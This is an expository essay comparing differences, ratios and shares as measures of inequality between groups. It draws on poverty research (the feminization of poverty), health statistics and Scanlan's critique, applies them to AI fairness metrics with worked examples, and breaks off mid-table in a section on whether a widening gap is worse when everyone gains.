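# Relative and Absolute Disparity in AI Performance and Harm: Can the Gap Between Groups Widen While Every Group Improves?

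## What the feminization of poverty measures

The feminization of poverty is a trend in which women, or the households they head, become poorer relative to men. The American researcher Diana Pearce introduced the term in 1978, and United Nations bodies adopted it in the 1990s. Because the trend is relative, it can occur even when poverty is falling among both women and men, if it falls faster among men.

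Artificial intelligence raises a similar measurement problem. Each new version of a speech-recognition program may make fewer mistakes for every group of speakers, yet improve fastest for the speakers it already served best. Each group's own error rate would then show steady progress, even though a comparison between groups may show growing inequality. Poverty researchers have argued about this problem for more than 40 years, and their definitions provide most of the terms needed to describe it in AI, though the analogy has limits.

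### Origins of the term

Pearce (1978), in *The Feminization of Poverty*, wrote that poverty "is rapidly becoming a female problem" in the United States. Some of her evidence measured women's share of the poor. Nearly two out of three poor adults in 1976 were women, and women headed almost half of all poor families. Other evidence compared women's incomes with men's. The median income of female-headed families fell from 56% of that of male-headed families in 1950 to 47% in 1974. She also reported that the number of poor families headed by women doubled between 1950 and 1976. Over the same period, female-headed families grew from 10.1% to 14% of all families. Some of that doubling would therefore have happened even if their risk of poverty had stayed the same, because there were more of these families.

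Pearce later described the trend mainly as a share. In *Women and Children in Poverty*, Pearce (1986) defined it by the rise of women-headed families from 36% to 50% of all poor families over two decades.

*Poverty Among Women in Latin America* (Medeiros and Costa, 2006) traces the claim's later international spread from the Beijing Platform for Action, which governments adopted at a 1995 UN conference on women, through two UN resolutions of 1996 and 2000, to a 2003 report for the UN Commission on the Status of Women. The Platform described the number of women in poverty as growing disproportionately to the number of men, especially in developing countries.

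The evidence for this claim was weaker than its influence suggests. According to the review by Medeiros and Costa, four later studies of the United States agreed with Pearce about the 1960s, but three of them rejected the trend for later years. In *Feminization of Poverty* (1989), Pearce herself (the publisher spells her name Pierce) suggested that the trend might have reversed, or that rising poverty among both men and women might have overwhelmed it.

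### Medeiros and Costa's definition

Part of the trouble was that writers meant different things by the term. Marcelo Medeiros and Joana Costa, of the International Poverty Centre in Brasília, tried to settle it. Medeiros and Costa (2008), in *What Do We Mean by “Feminization of Poverty”?*, define the feminization of poverty as "a change in poverty levels that is biased against women or female-headed households." More exactly, they mean an increase in the difference between the poverty levels of women and men, or between those of female-headed households and households headed by men or couples. Write *W* for women's poverty rate and *M* for men's. Poverty feminizes between two dates if

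*W* − *M* at the later date > *W* − *M* at the earlier date.

Feminization in this sense is a process, whereas a higher poverty rate among women in a single year is a state. Many studies with "feminization" in their titles measure only the state. Medeiros and Costa argue that the state shows how large a problem remains, while the process shows whether a society is reducing or increasing its bias against women.

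The definition also compares women with men, so poverty can feminize without women becoming poorer. It does so when poverty falls sharply among men and only slightly among women. Medeiros and Costa (2006) reject defining feminization as any rise in women's poverty, because a recession that impoverished everyone would then "feminize" and "masculinize" poverty at once.

The difference in the inequality above can be positive or negative, so poverty can feminize by Medeiros and Costa's definition even as the size of the gap between two groups shrinks. In Mexico between 1992 and 2002, poverty rose from 37% to 41% in female-headed families with children and fell from 47% to 42% among couples with children. Medeiros and Costa count this as feminization between types of household, although couples with children were still slightly poorer in 2002. The difference had moved from −10 to −1 percentage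 points.

Across the eight Latin American countries they studied, they found no relevant increase in the difference in poverty between women and men. They found an increase between female-headed and male-headed households only in Mexico and Argentina. In Argentina, the gap widened as poverty rose in both groups, from 29% to 48% among female-headed families with children and from 27% to 43% among couples with children.

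Medeiros and Costa subtracted the two poverty rates rather than dividing them, because a poverty rate is already a ratio and small differences in percentage points can produce large ratios. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by one point, as do rates of 41% and 40%, but the first pair has a ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of 1.025. This is a good reason not to report a ratio alone. It does not show that the difference is the right measure, since a person who faces twice the risk of someone else may reasonably care about that too.

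### Women's share of the poor

Pearce's older, share-based definition survives alongside this one. On it, poverty feminizes when women, or female-headed households, make up a growing fraction of the poor. Medeiros and Costa object that this fraction responds to changes in the make-up of the population as well as to changes in anyone's risk of poverty. A little algebra makes the objection precise:

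(poor women ÷ poor men) = (all women ÷ all men) × (women's poverty rate ÷ men's poverty rate).

The left side determines women's share of the poor. The right side multiplies the relative size of the groups by the ratio of their poverty rates, so a change in either alone will change the share. Suppose that 60 of 200 female-headed households, or 30%, are poor. If their poverty rate rises to 40% while their total number falls to 150, the number of poor female-headed households is still 60. If nothing changes among other households, female-headed households still make up the same share of poor households, and an analyst who looks only at the share misses the large rise in their poverty rate.

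*A feminização da pobreza no Brasil e seus determinantes* (de Souza, Penteado and colleagues, 2020) repeats a claim, which it attributes to the UN Development Programme's 1995 report, that women make up 70% of the world's poor. Women are about half of humanity, so by the same equation the figure implies that a woman's risk of poverty was about 2.3 times a man's (70 ÷ 30). That ratio is hard to reconcile with the literature that Medeiros and Costa reviewed, in which women were poorer than men in some countries but not in many others.

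An official planning a welfare programme still needs to know what share of the poor are single mothers, whatever the cause. But that share is an unreliable measure of whether women's risk of poverty has grown faster than men's.

### Households and individuals

Both definitions depend on surveys that measure poverty by household. *Gender and Poverty in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a World Bank study by Buitrago-Hernandez, Maquera Sardon and colleagues (2025), describes the usual procedure. Researchers add up a household's income, divide it by the number of members, and compare the result with a poverty line, which in this study is $6.85 a day at 2017 purchasing power. If the result is below the line, they classify every member of the household as poor.

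A husband and wife who live together are therefore counted as either both poor or both not poor, no matter who earns or spends the money. Poverty rates for women and men can differ only because some households, such as those of single mothers, contain more women than men. Most people live in households with both sexes, so the two rates rise and fall almost together. Medeiros and Costa found that in Brazil the poverty rates of both sexes fell from 54% to 40% between 1983 and 2003.

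The bias need not always run against women. Buitrago-Hernandez and colleagues cite two estimates of consumption within households, one from Brazil in which men receive a slightly larger share and one from Mexico in which women do. To gauge how much the problem matters for trends, Medeiros and Costa recalculated poverty assuming that earners kept anything from none to all of their income for themselves. They ran 432 tests, also varying the poverty line and the measure of poverty, and the conclusion changed with the line or the assumed sharing in only 12. This is somewhat reassuring, but they applied the same sharing rule at the start and end of each period, so they could not detect a change in how families share.

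Buitrago-Hernandez and colleagues compared poverty among women and men of the same age in 15 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean. Poverty fell between about 2007 and about 2021, but the largest gap against women at any age grew from 5 percentage points, among people in their twenties, to 7 points, among those aged 25 to 34. The gap also lasted later in life, until ages 35 to 39 in the earlier surveys and 45 to 49 in the later ones. Among children and people past 50, females were not noticeably poorer than males.

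This is the clearest modern case of poverty falling and feminizing together. But nearly all of the later surveys date from 2020 or 2021, so the pandemic may account for some of the widening. The gap itself existed before the pandemic, as *Feminización de la pobreza en América Latina* (2022) documents in 17 countries. In *The hidden gender gap in Latin America's poverty decline*, a shorter account of the World Bank work, Buitrago-Hernandez, Maquera Sardón and colleagues find the largest gap among people aged 31 to 50 with no children at home. They suspect this is a lasting effect of women's earlier breaks from work.

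### Two answers for Brazil

Two studies of Brazil in overlapping years reached opposite conclusions. de Souza and colleagues compared households by the sex of the self-declared head. They counted a household as poor if its income per person was below half the minimum wage, adjusted for inflation, and also took account of whether it had piped water, a bathroom, a stove and a refrigerator. Between 2001 and 2015, poverty fell from 46.4% to 20.0% in female-headed households and from 57.0% to 18.5% in male-headed ones. They concluded that poverty had feminized. Female-headed households were the poorer group in 3 of Brazil's 26 states and federal district in 2001, and in 18 in 2015.

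do Carmo (2019), in *Feminização da pobreza no Brasil no período 2004-2015*, an undergraduate thesis, examined women's share of poor individuals. It stayed between 51% and 53% throughout. Women's share of the poor grew by 1.6% over the period and their share of the whole population by 0.76%, which do Carmo judged too slight a divergence to call feminization. She did not test female-headed households.

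The two studies disagree mainly because of the choice between households and individuals, rather than the difference in definitions. Women headed 26.3% of Brazilian households in 2001 and 42.2% in 2015. Combined with the poverty rates above, these figures imply that female-headed households rose from about 22% of all poor households to about 44%. A share-based measure would therefore have shown a much larger feminization than de Souza and colleagues found for the same households. Medeiros and Costa mention the same split in Canada, where Dooley's 1994 study found feminization between 1973 and 1990 by household head but none by sex.

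The amount of feminization depends on the definition. If women had still headed 26.3% of households in 2015, they would have headed about 28% of poor households. Roughly 5 points of the 22-point growth in women's share of poor household heads therefore reflect a change in the risk of poverty, and the rest reflect the growing number of households that women head.

The difference that de Souza and colleagues report as growing went from −10.7 points to +1.5. Poverty shifted against female-headed households, as the definition requires, but the gap between the two groups became much smaller. The term "female-headed household" also probably did not mean the same thing in both years. De Souza and colleagues believe that two large welfare and housing programmes, which preferred to register a woman as the responsible adult, helped to raise the number of declared female heads. Medeiros and Costa say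 that their measure is free of composition effects. It is unaffected by the size of a group, but it can still change when different kinds of household start to join the group.

### Levels, differences, ratios and shares

An invented example from AI shows how these quantities differ. Suppose automatic gates at an airport compare each traveller's face with their passport photograph, and 1,000 travellers from each of two groups, A and B, use the gates. The airport then installs a better version of the software, and another 1,000 travellers from each group use the gates.

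| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Level: travellers in group A wrongly rejected | 12% | 8% |
| Level: travellers in group B wrongly rejected | 6% | 3% |
| Difference (A minus B) | 6 points | 5 points |
| Ratio of harms (A ÷ B) | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Ratio of successes (A ÷ B) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Group A's share of all those wrongly rejected | 67% | 73% |

A *level* is one group's own rate of a good or bad outcome. A *difference* is one group's rate minus another's, in percentage points, and a *ratio* is one group's rate divided by another's. A *share* is the fraction of the people harmed who belong to one group. "Gap" here means any inequality between groups.

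Both groups are better off with the second version, and the difference between them has narrowed a little. The ratio of group A's risk of harm to group B's has risen from 2 to 2.7. The ratio of successes, calculated from the same travellers, has moved slightly toward equality, so a ratio means little unless the reader knows whether it compares harms or successes. Group A's share of wrongful rejections has also risen, but only because the groups stayed the same size. If only 500 people from group A had used the gates the second time, they would have accounted for 40 of the 70 wrongful rejections, and the group's share would have fallen to 57%.

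The word "relative" can refer to two of these choices, and confusing them causes much needless disagreement. Medeiros and Costa call a measure relative when it compares groups with each other instead of following one group over time. Statisticians often call a ratio a relative disparity and a difference an absolute disparity. As Medeiros and Costa define it, the feminization of poverty is relative because it compares women with men, but it is also an absolute disparity because it subtracts one rate from the other.

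### Rates and fairness criteria in AI

Much research on fairness in AI concerns programs that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether a bank should lend to an applicant. Three rates describe how such a program treats a group. The *selection rate* is the fraction of the group that the program approves. The *true positive rate* is the fraction approved among those who deserve approval, here those who would repay. The *false positive rate* is the fraction approved among those who do not deserve it.

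In a hypothetical example, a program screens 100 loan applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 would repay. The program approves 40 of them and 10 of the 50 who would default, so its selection rate is 50%, its true positive rate 80% and its false positive rate 20%. In group B, 70 would repay. The program approves 56 of them and 6 of the 30 who would default, so its true and false positive rates are again 80% and 20%, but its selection rate is 62%.

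The best-known fairness criteria each require one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. Here, *Ŷ* = 1 means the applicant is approved, *Y* = 1 means the applicant would repay, and *G* is the applicant's group.

- *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G*) is the same for every group. The lending program fails, by a difference of 12 points or a ratio of 0.81.
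- *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G*) is the same for every group. The program passes.
- *Equalized odds* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The program passes this too.

These criteria are relative in Medeiros and Costa's sense. A worse program might approve only half of the people who would repay, in both groups, and still approve 20% of those who would default. It would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds as well as the program above, although 30% of the applicants in each group who would repay would lose loans that the program above would have approved. Each criterion also describes a state, so to find a trend, an auditor has to calculate the rates for two versions of a program. Since real programs almost never achieve exact equality, the auditor must also decide whether to report the remaining gap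 as a difference or as a ratio.

A high selection rate favours a group when selection is a benefit, such as a bank's approval. It burdens the group when a program picks out people for a fraud investigation, where a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion.

Speech recognition has its own measure, *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words the speaker said. A program that gets 6 words wrong, leaves out 3 and inserts 1 in a 100-word passage has a word error rate of 10%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count. The word error rate for one group of speakers is a level, and measuring disparity requires comparing it with another group's rate.

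Some researchers report *worst-group performance*, which is how well a system performs for the group it serves worst, instead of comparing groups. A developer cannot improve this measure by making the system worse for everyone else.

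## How levels, differences and ratios move when every group improves

In the airport example, both groups improved, and the difference between them narrowed while the ratio of harms widened. Other updates that help both groups can widen both measures or narrow both, depending on how far each group's rate falls.

Suppose the software wrongly rejects 20% of travellers in group A and 10% in group B. The table shows three possible updates, each of which lowers both rates.

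| | Group A rejected | Group B rejected | Difference | Ratio of harms (A ÷ B) | Ratio of successes (A ÷ B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Difference narrows, ratio of harms widens | 12% | 4% | 8 points | 3.0 | 0.92 |
| Both widen | 18% | 5% | 13 points | 3.6 | 0.86 |
| Both narrow | 8% | 5% | 3 points | 1.6 | 0.97 |

If the rates fall from 20% and 10% to 12% and 4%, the airport's manager can say the gap has shrunk by a fifth, because the difference fell from 10 percentage points to 8, while a campaigner for group A can say it has grown by half, because the ratio rose from 2 to 3.

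When group B's rate falls, group A's higher rate must fall further to keep the ratio constant than to keep the difference constant. Suppose group A's rate starts at 20% and an update halves group B's rate from 10% to 5%. Group A's rate must fall to 15% to keep the difference at 10 points, and to 10% to keep the ratio at 2. If it lands between 10% and 15%, the difference narrows and the ratio rises.

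Khoat Than, of the Hanoi University of Science and Technology, gives an exact rule for the ratio. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, supposes that an update multiplies each group's rate of harm by its own improvement factor, γ. Then

new ratio ÷ old ratio = γ for group A ÷ γ for group B.

The update to 12% and 4% multiplies group A's error rate by 0.6 and group B's by 0.4, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, from 2 to 3. The ratio grows whenever the worse-off group's error rate falls by a smaller percentage than the better-off group's, however much both improve. If a developer reports that errors fell by 40% for the worse-off group and 60% for the other, readers can therefore infer that the ratio grew.

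### The impossible case

One combination is missing from the table, a wider difference with a smaller ratio of harms. It cannot occur when both rates fall. Write *p* for group A's rate of harm and *q* for group B's, with *p* larger than *q*. Call the difference *D* and the ratio *R*. Since *p* = *Rq*,

*D* = *p* − *q* = *q*(*R* − 1).

When both groups improve, *q* falls. If *R* also falls, both factors on the right shrink, so *D* shrinks too. The difference can therefore widen only if the ratio of harms also widens.

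Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, prove this for rates of disease and work through the remaining cases. When both rates rise, the difference cannot narrow while the ratio widens. When one group's rate rises and the other's falls, the difference and the ratio always move in the same direction.

The proof assumes that group A starts out worse off. Medeiros and Costa's definition of feminization also allows women to start out less poor than men, and then the difference can rise while the ratio falls. Suppose women's poverty fell from 10% to 4% and men's from 20% to 10%. The difference, women's rate minus men's, would rise from −10 to −6 percentage points, so poverty would have feminized under this definition, even though women's risk fell from half of men's to two-fifths.

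How often the difference and the ratio move in opposite directions depends on how far apart the groups start. Moonesinghe and Beckles let each group's rate change by a random amount, with any change smaller than the rate itself equally likely. For groups starting at 20% and 10%, their formulas imply that random improvements narrow both the difference and the ratio half the time and widen both a quarter of the time. In the remaining quarter, the difference narrows and the ratio widens. This mixed result is rare when the groups start at 20% and 19%, but it occurs nearly half the time when they start at 20% and 0.1%.

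Whatever helps one group usually helps the other, so real improvements are not random in this way. The calculation still gives reason to expect trouble where a system already works almost perfectly for one group and only passably for another.

### Successes and failures

The ratio of successes adds another complication. James Scanlan, a Washington lawyer who has written about it since 1987, usually explains it with a test. In the version in *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014), 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. The examiners then lower the pass mark, and the failure rates drop to 5% and 13%.

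The ratio of the disadvantaged group's failure rate to the advantaged group's has risen from 1.85 to 2.6, and the same ratio for pass rates has risen from 0.79 to 0.92. Relative inequality has therefore grown when measured by failure rates and shrunk when measured by pass rates, though no candidate's score has changed.

The new pass mark turns a fail into a pass for 24 of every 100 candidates in the disadvantaged group and 15 of every 100 in the advantaged group, a disadvantaged-to-advantaged ratio of 1.6. The ratio among the original failures was higher, at 1.85, so removing these candidates raises the ratio among those who still fail. The ratio among the original passes was much lower, at 0.79, so adding these candidates brings the ratio among passes closer to 1.

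The difference fell from 17 points to 8 in this example, in step with the ratio of successes. Scanlan points out that whenever one of the two ratios moves against the difference, the other ratio moves with it. For two groups that both improve, this follows from the algebra above and a companion formula. Group A's success rate is 1 − *p*, and

ratio of successes = 1 ÷ (1 + *D* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

As group A improves, its success rate, 1 − *p*, grows. If *D* shrinks at the same time, the ratio of successes must move closer to 1. If *D* grows instead, the ratio of harms must move further from 1. In each case, the other ratio can move in either direction.

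In the earlier example, an update halves group B's rate of wrongful rejection to 5%. Group A's rate must fall below 15.6% for the ratio of successes to improve, below 15% for the difference to narrow, and below 10% for the ratio of harms to narrow. When harms are already fairly uncommon, narrowing the ratio of harms requires by far the largest drop in group A's rate.

### When Scanlan's pattern holds

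Scanlan argues that, as in the pass-mark example, the ratio between two groups' rates of experiencing an outcome tends to grow as the outcome becomes rarer, while the ratio between their rates of avoiding it tends to shrink.

The tendency comes from the shape of overlapping distributions. Scanlan's test scores follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages half a standard deviation apart (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). Let *x* be a score, counted in standard deviations from the disadvantaged group's average. The ratio of the disadvantaged group's curve to the advantaged group's at that score is

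e^(0.125 − 0.5*x*).

At the original pass mark, where *x* is −0.33, the disadvantaged group's curve is about 1.3 times as high as the other. At the lower pass mark, where *x* is −1.13, it is twice as high, and the ratio keeps growing as *x* falls. Each cut in the pass mark therefore makes the disadvantaged group more over-represented among the remaining failures.

Lambert and Subramanian (2014), in *Disparities in socio-economic outcomes*, stated this observation as a theorem about incomes. They call a group disadvantaged only if it meets a strict condition, in effect that its members tend to be the poorer ones within any band of incomes. They conclude that Scanlan's pattern must follow from this condition. Thomas and Hettmansperger (2017), in *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX*, object that Lambert and Subramanian did not prove the result and covered only quantities that cannot be negative,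 which excludes the bell curve. They supply a proof that includes it. The result depends on the ratio of the two groups' curves never rising as scores rise.

Two bell curves satisfy this condition everywhere only if they are equally wide. If the advantaged group's test scores had the same average but were a quarter more spread out, about 25% of that group would fail at the original pass mark and 10% at the lower one. The disadvantaged group's failure rates would still be 37% and 13%, so lowering the pass mark would reduce the ratio of failure rates from about 1.5 to 1.3.

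Thomas and Hettmansperger accept that the pattern often holds over the range that matters in practice. They mainly object that Scanlan extends it by analogy to situations nothing like a test. For example, he applied it to arrest warrants in Ferguson, Missouri, without data on how the risk of arrest was distributed.

Their objection matters for AI too. Changing the score at which a lending program approves applicants is much like moving a pass mark, so Scanlan's pattern is a reasonable first guess at the result. But retraining the program changes the scores themselves, and may change them quite differently for each group. If it does, the theorem does not predict which way the ratios will move.

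### Infant mortality and mammograms

Health statistics provide long records of groups that improved together. *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities* (Keppel, Pamuk and Lynch, 2005), a report from the US National Center for Health Statistics, compared infant deaths per 1,000 births across ethnic groups in 1990 and 2000. Infants of Asian or Pacific Islander mothers had the lowest death rate, which fell from 6.6 to 4.9. Comparisons of three other groups with this one show all three possible outcomes.

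| Mother's group | Deaths per 1,000, 1990 | Deaths per 1,000, 2000 | Difference | Ratio of harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic Black | 16.9 | 13.6 | 10.3 → 8.7 | 2.56 → 2.78 |
| Non-Hispanic white | 7.2 | 5.7 | 0.6 → 0.8 | 1.09 → 1.16 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 13.1 | 8.3 | 6.5 → 3.4 | 1.98 → 1.69 |

Over a longer period, Moonesinghe and Beckles report that the difference between Black and white infant mortality in the United States fell from 17.1 deaths per 1,000 births in 1950 to 9.1 in 1988, while the ratio rose from 1.64 to 2.07. These figures imply that the Black rate fell from about 44 to 18 and the white rate from about 27 to 8.5, so both fell by more than half. The ratio of Black to white survival rates also moved slightly closer to equality, from 0.982 to 0.991. Almost any change in a ratio so close to 1 looks trivial, which is a good reason not to judge disparities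 in deaths by the ratio of survival rates.

The ratio had been rising, but between 1999 and 2010 the Black rate fell by 19% and the white rate by 10%, and both the difference and the ratio shrank.

In data on mammography, the two ratios moved in opposite directions, so someone could accurately have reported either progress or a lack of it. Keppel and colleagues compared the share of women aged 40 and over who had had a mammogram in the previous two years. Between 1990 and 1998, it rose from 52.7% to 68.0% among non-Hispanic white women and from 45.2% to 60.2% among Hispanic women. The difference barely changed, from 7.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Hispanic women's rate of having a mammogram rose from 0.86 to 0.89 times white women's, while their rate of not having one rose from 1.16 to 1.24 times white women's.

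### Scanlan's case against the standard measures

Scanlan concludes from such examples that neither ratio is sound on its own, and neither is the difference. The difference tends to grow as a rare outcome becomes more common, and to shrink once most people in both groups have it.

Scanlan asks readers to imagine four employers hiring from the same pool of applicants. He generated each employer's hiring rates for advantaged and disadvantaged applicants from the same two bell curves, half a standard deviation apart, changing only the cutoff. One employer hires 20% of advantaged and 9% of disadvantaged applicants, and another hires 80% and 63.4%. The ratio of hiring rates makes the first look the most biased of the four and the second the least, while the ratio of rejection rates reverses the order. The difference in rates makes a third employer, which hires 70% and 51%, look the most biased.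 Scanlan calls it "manifestly absurd" to say that one employer is more biased in selecting people and another in rejecting them.

The mistake can have practical consequences. According to Scanlan, US regulators urged mortgage lenders to relax their criteria because minority applicants had much higher rejection rates, then kept judging lenders by the ratio of rejection rates. Relaxing the criteria tends to raise that ratio, so lenders who complied increased their risk of a discrimination suit.

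Scanlan makes the same criticism of research on the feminization of poverty, which he calls "a misguided concept". Between 1959 and the early 1970s, poverty in the United States fell by a smaller proportion among female-headed families than among other groups, which helped create the impression that poverty was feminizing. Scanlan says that female-headed families gained especially when the change is counted in percentage points. This is a fair objection to claims that rest on the ratio. It does not apply to Medeiros and Costa, who subtract one poverty rate from the other, but his objection to differences does.

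In place of the usual measures Scanlan proposes an "estimated effect size". It converts each group's rate into a position on a standard bell curve and takes the distance between the two:

estimated effect size = *z*(*p*) − *z*(*q*),

where *z*(*p*) is the point on the curve with a fraction *p* of the population below it. Moving the pass mark leaves this distance unchanged, at about half a standard deviation in the test example. The aim is to remove whatever part of a trend comes merely from the outcome growing rarer or more common.

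For the airport gates, the formula gives 0.44 before any update. It gives 0.58 after the update to 12% for group A and 4% for group B, 0.73 after the update to 18% and 5%, and 0.24 after the update to 8% and 5%. The update to 12% and 4% is informative because it narrows the difference but widens the ratio of harms. A simple change of cutoff that lowered group B's rate to 4% would have lowered group A's to about 9.5%. Group A's rate fell only to 12%, so on this measure the update favoured group B.

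In other cases the estimate and the ratio of harms move in opposite directions. Scanlan cites a study of a rule requiring hepatitis B vaccination for school entry. Vaccination rose from 46% to 89% among white ninth-graders and from 32% to 84% among Black ninth-graders. The ratio of the Black unvaccinated rate to the white one rose from 1.26 to 1.45, but the estimated effect size fell from 0.37 to 0.24. With final vaccination rates of 89% and 84%, it is hard to believe that the rule made access to vaccines less equal.

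Scanlan admits that the method assumes bell curves and that one can rarely be sure the data follow them. Thomas and Hettmansperger found that bell curves fitted his own poverty data badly. For the infant mortality figures from 1950 and 1988, the formula gives about 0.22 and 0.28, which suggests that the widening ratio reflected more than falling death rates. But those estimates depend on the extreme tails of two assumed curves, so a small error in their shape could account for the change.

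The method also cannot be applied to some measures of AI performance. Word error rate, for example, can exceed 100%, so it has no corresponding success rate and cannot be placed on a bell curve.

More fundamentally, Scanlan uses the estimated effect size to judge whether the forces that separate two groups have grown stronger, which is a narrower question than he allows. An investigator looking for bias in an employer's decisions is looking for a single truth, and has no reason to expect a ratio or a difference alone to reveal it. But people also care about the harm itself. If travellers in group A face three times the risk of rejection that others face, that harm still matters to them even if a bell curve predicted the ratio.

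### Replies from health statisticians

The National Center for Health Statistics responded to the problem partly by adopting a convention. Keppel and colleagues recommend measuring disparities both as differences and in relative terms, and expressing every indicator as an adverse event when comparing ratios across different aspects of health, for instance by counting women without a mammogram. This makes the statistics consistent, but Scanlan replies that it merely replaces a ratio that tends to show health care becoming more equal with one that tends to show it becoming less equal. He is right that a convention cannot settle which ratio better reflects the underlying inequality, though readers at least know what they are comparing.

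Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, tested how strong the tendency is by comparing the poorest and richest 40% of the population in 43 low- and middle-income countries. They looked at deaths before the age of five, childhood immunization, and skilled care before and during birth. Ratios tended to be larger where an outcome was rarer. Differences were small where an outcome was very rare or very common and largest in between. Both measures depended on the overall level, so this dependence is no reason to prefer one to the other.

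Part of the explanation is that a high overall success rate limits how far apart the groups' success rates can be. Suppose half a population is poor, half is rich, and 90% of everyone is immunized. The most unequal arrangement is 100% of the rich and 80% of the poor, which gives a ratio of 1.25 and a difference of 20 points. If an AI system succeeds 99% of the time across two groups of equal size, the difference cannot exceed two points, so its developer should not take credit for a small difference. The ratio of harms has no such limit, because all the remaining errors could fall on one group.

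The pattern was much weaker for child deaths than for care during birth. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan combined fairly low child mortality with ratios of only 1.01 and 1.15, so Houweling and colleagues reject Scanlan's earlier suggestion that ratios almost inevitably rise as mortality falls. The ratios of successes and harms did not usually rank countries in opposite orders. But the choice of ratio mattered a great deal in Brazil, where poor women were more than 20 times as likely as rich women to give birth without skilled help, while rich women were only 1.38 times as likely to have it.

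Eikemo, Skalická and Avendano (2009), in *Variations in relative health inequalities*, ran a similar test in Europe, comparing people by education. Across age groups in 23 countries, the rate of poor health was only weakly correlated with the ratio between education groups (−0.22, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation was −0.67 where at least half of people reported poor health, and there was no correlation where fewer did. For deaths, the correlation was around −0.4.

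These results show that the overall level does not determine the size of a ratio. They do not refute Scanlan's claim about what happens when only a cutoff moves, because countries and age groups also differ in how unequal they really are. Both studies also mainly compare populations rather than follow them over time. Houweling and colleagues suggest comparing places with similar overall levels where possible. About 55% of births in both Malawi and Peru had skilled help, but the difference between rich and poor was 23 percentage points in Malawi and 60 in Peru. By the same reasoning, comparing two AI systems with about the same overall error rate is fairer than comparing a system with its much better successor.

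### Equal proportions or equal amounts

Part of the disagreement is about values, and more data won't resolve that part. Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei (2022), in *When the technical is also normative*, describe it in terms of which changes leave inequality the same. Ratios are *scale-invariant*, meaning they stay the same when everyone's outcome is multiplied by the same number, while differences are *translation-invariant*, meaning they stay the same when the same amount is added to everyone's outcome.

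Suppose two groups have harm rates of 20% and 10%. A scale-invariant measure of disparity stays the same if the rates fall to 10% and 5%, while a translation-invariant measure stays the same if they fall to 15% and 5%. Both measures are mathematically valid, so whoever chooses between them is deciding what it means for two groups to progress equally.

Rates that run from 0% to 100% add one more choice, because they can be measured by what people have attained or by how far they fall short. In a 2015 article that Moonesinghe and Beckles summarize, Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie distinguish a relative measure of attainments from a relative measure of shortfalls. They recommend using an explicit value judgement to choose between these two measures and the difference. Some economists avoid this choice by requiring a measure that gives the same size of gap either way, which the difference does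 but neither ratio does. Contoyannis and colleagues note that this requirement is itself a judgement that health and ill-health deserve equal weight.

Public opinion gives little guidance. Contoyannis and colleagues cite two surveys about income in which about a third of respondents made choices consistent with scale invariance, while a sixth in one and 22% in the other favoured translation invariance. They knew of no such evidence for health.

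Moonesinghe and Beckles suggest using the difference to judge whether a disparity is shrinking and the ratio to judge whether it is on its way to disappearing. If two groups' rates of harm keep falling but one stays at twice the other, the difference will shrink, but the groups will not become equal until the harm reaches zero.

### Ratios when harms are rare

Than argues for using ratios in AI, starting with Medeiros and Costa's objection that a difference of one percentage point produces a large ratio when both rates are low. Than considers this a strength, because a group with an error rate of 2% faces twice the risk of a group with a rate of 1%.

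Than gives other reasons for using ratios. As a system improves for everyone, the difference tends to shrink because there are fewer errors left, which can hide that one group is falling behind proportionally. A limit on the difference also allows large ratios. If an auditor tolerates any difference below one percentage point, error rates of 0.9% and 0.01% pass the audit although one is 90 times the other. Than adds that regulators already use ratios, as in the US four-fifths rule, but that rule compares selection rates, so it doesn't specifically support using a ratio of harms.

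When both error rates are tiny, their ratio can be almost meaningless. If one group has two errors in 10,000 attempts and another has one error in the same number, the ratio is 2, but one more error in the second group would reduce it to 1. More training data does not necessarily fix this. Suppose that, with *n* training examples, one group's error rate is 1/*n* and another's is 1/*n*². As *n* grows, both rates and the difference between them approach zero, but the ratio equals *n* and grows without limit.

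Than's remedy, devised for a theorem on unavoidable trade-offs, is to put a floor, *c*, under the rate in the denominator:

adjusted ratio = one group's rate ÷ the larger of *c* and the other group's rate.

If the ratio's denominator has a floor of 1%, rates of 4% and 2% still give a ratio of 2. Rates of 5% and 0.1% give 5 instead of 50, which is still high enough to signal a disparity. Rates of 0.02% and 0.01% give 0.02 instead of 2, so the ratio no longer shows the disparity.

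This sensibly prevents negligible rates from dominating an audit, but below the floor, a ratio of 1 no longer means equality. Rates of 0.8% and 0.2% give an adjusted ratio of 0.8, which suggests that the first group is doing better, although its error rate is four times as high. The right floor also depends on the harm. One wrongful rejection per 1,000 travellers may be too few to worry about at an airport gate, where an officer can check the passport by hand, while one wrongful arrest per 1,000 people would be a scandal. An auditor who uses a floor should therefore publish it along with both groups' error rates, so readers can see what it has removed.

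## Whether a wider gap is worse when everyone gains

An auditor can use differences and ratios to find out whether a gap has widened, but still has to decide whether the change was bad. Philosophers have argued about this mainly through two cases, one where everyone gains but the gap widens and another where the gap closes but nobody gains.

One of the updates to the airport gates described earlier helps both groups but widens the gap in harm, whether measured as a difference or a ratio. The airport could instead close the gap by making the gates worse at recognizing people in group B, until they wrongly rejected group B as often as group A.

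Philosophers usually compare how well off people are, rather than error rates. Suppose that groups A and B are equally large, and that every unit of well-being in the table is an equal benefit to whoever receives it. (Nobody can measure well-being this precisely, but round numbers make the theories easier to compare.)

| | Group A | Group B | Difference (B minus A) | Ratio of well-being (B ÷ A) |
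|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 60 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Everyone gains, gap widens | 45 | 80 | 35 | 1.8 |
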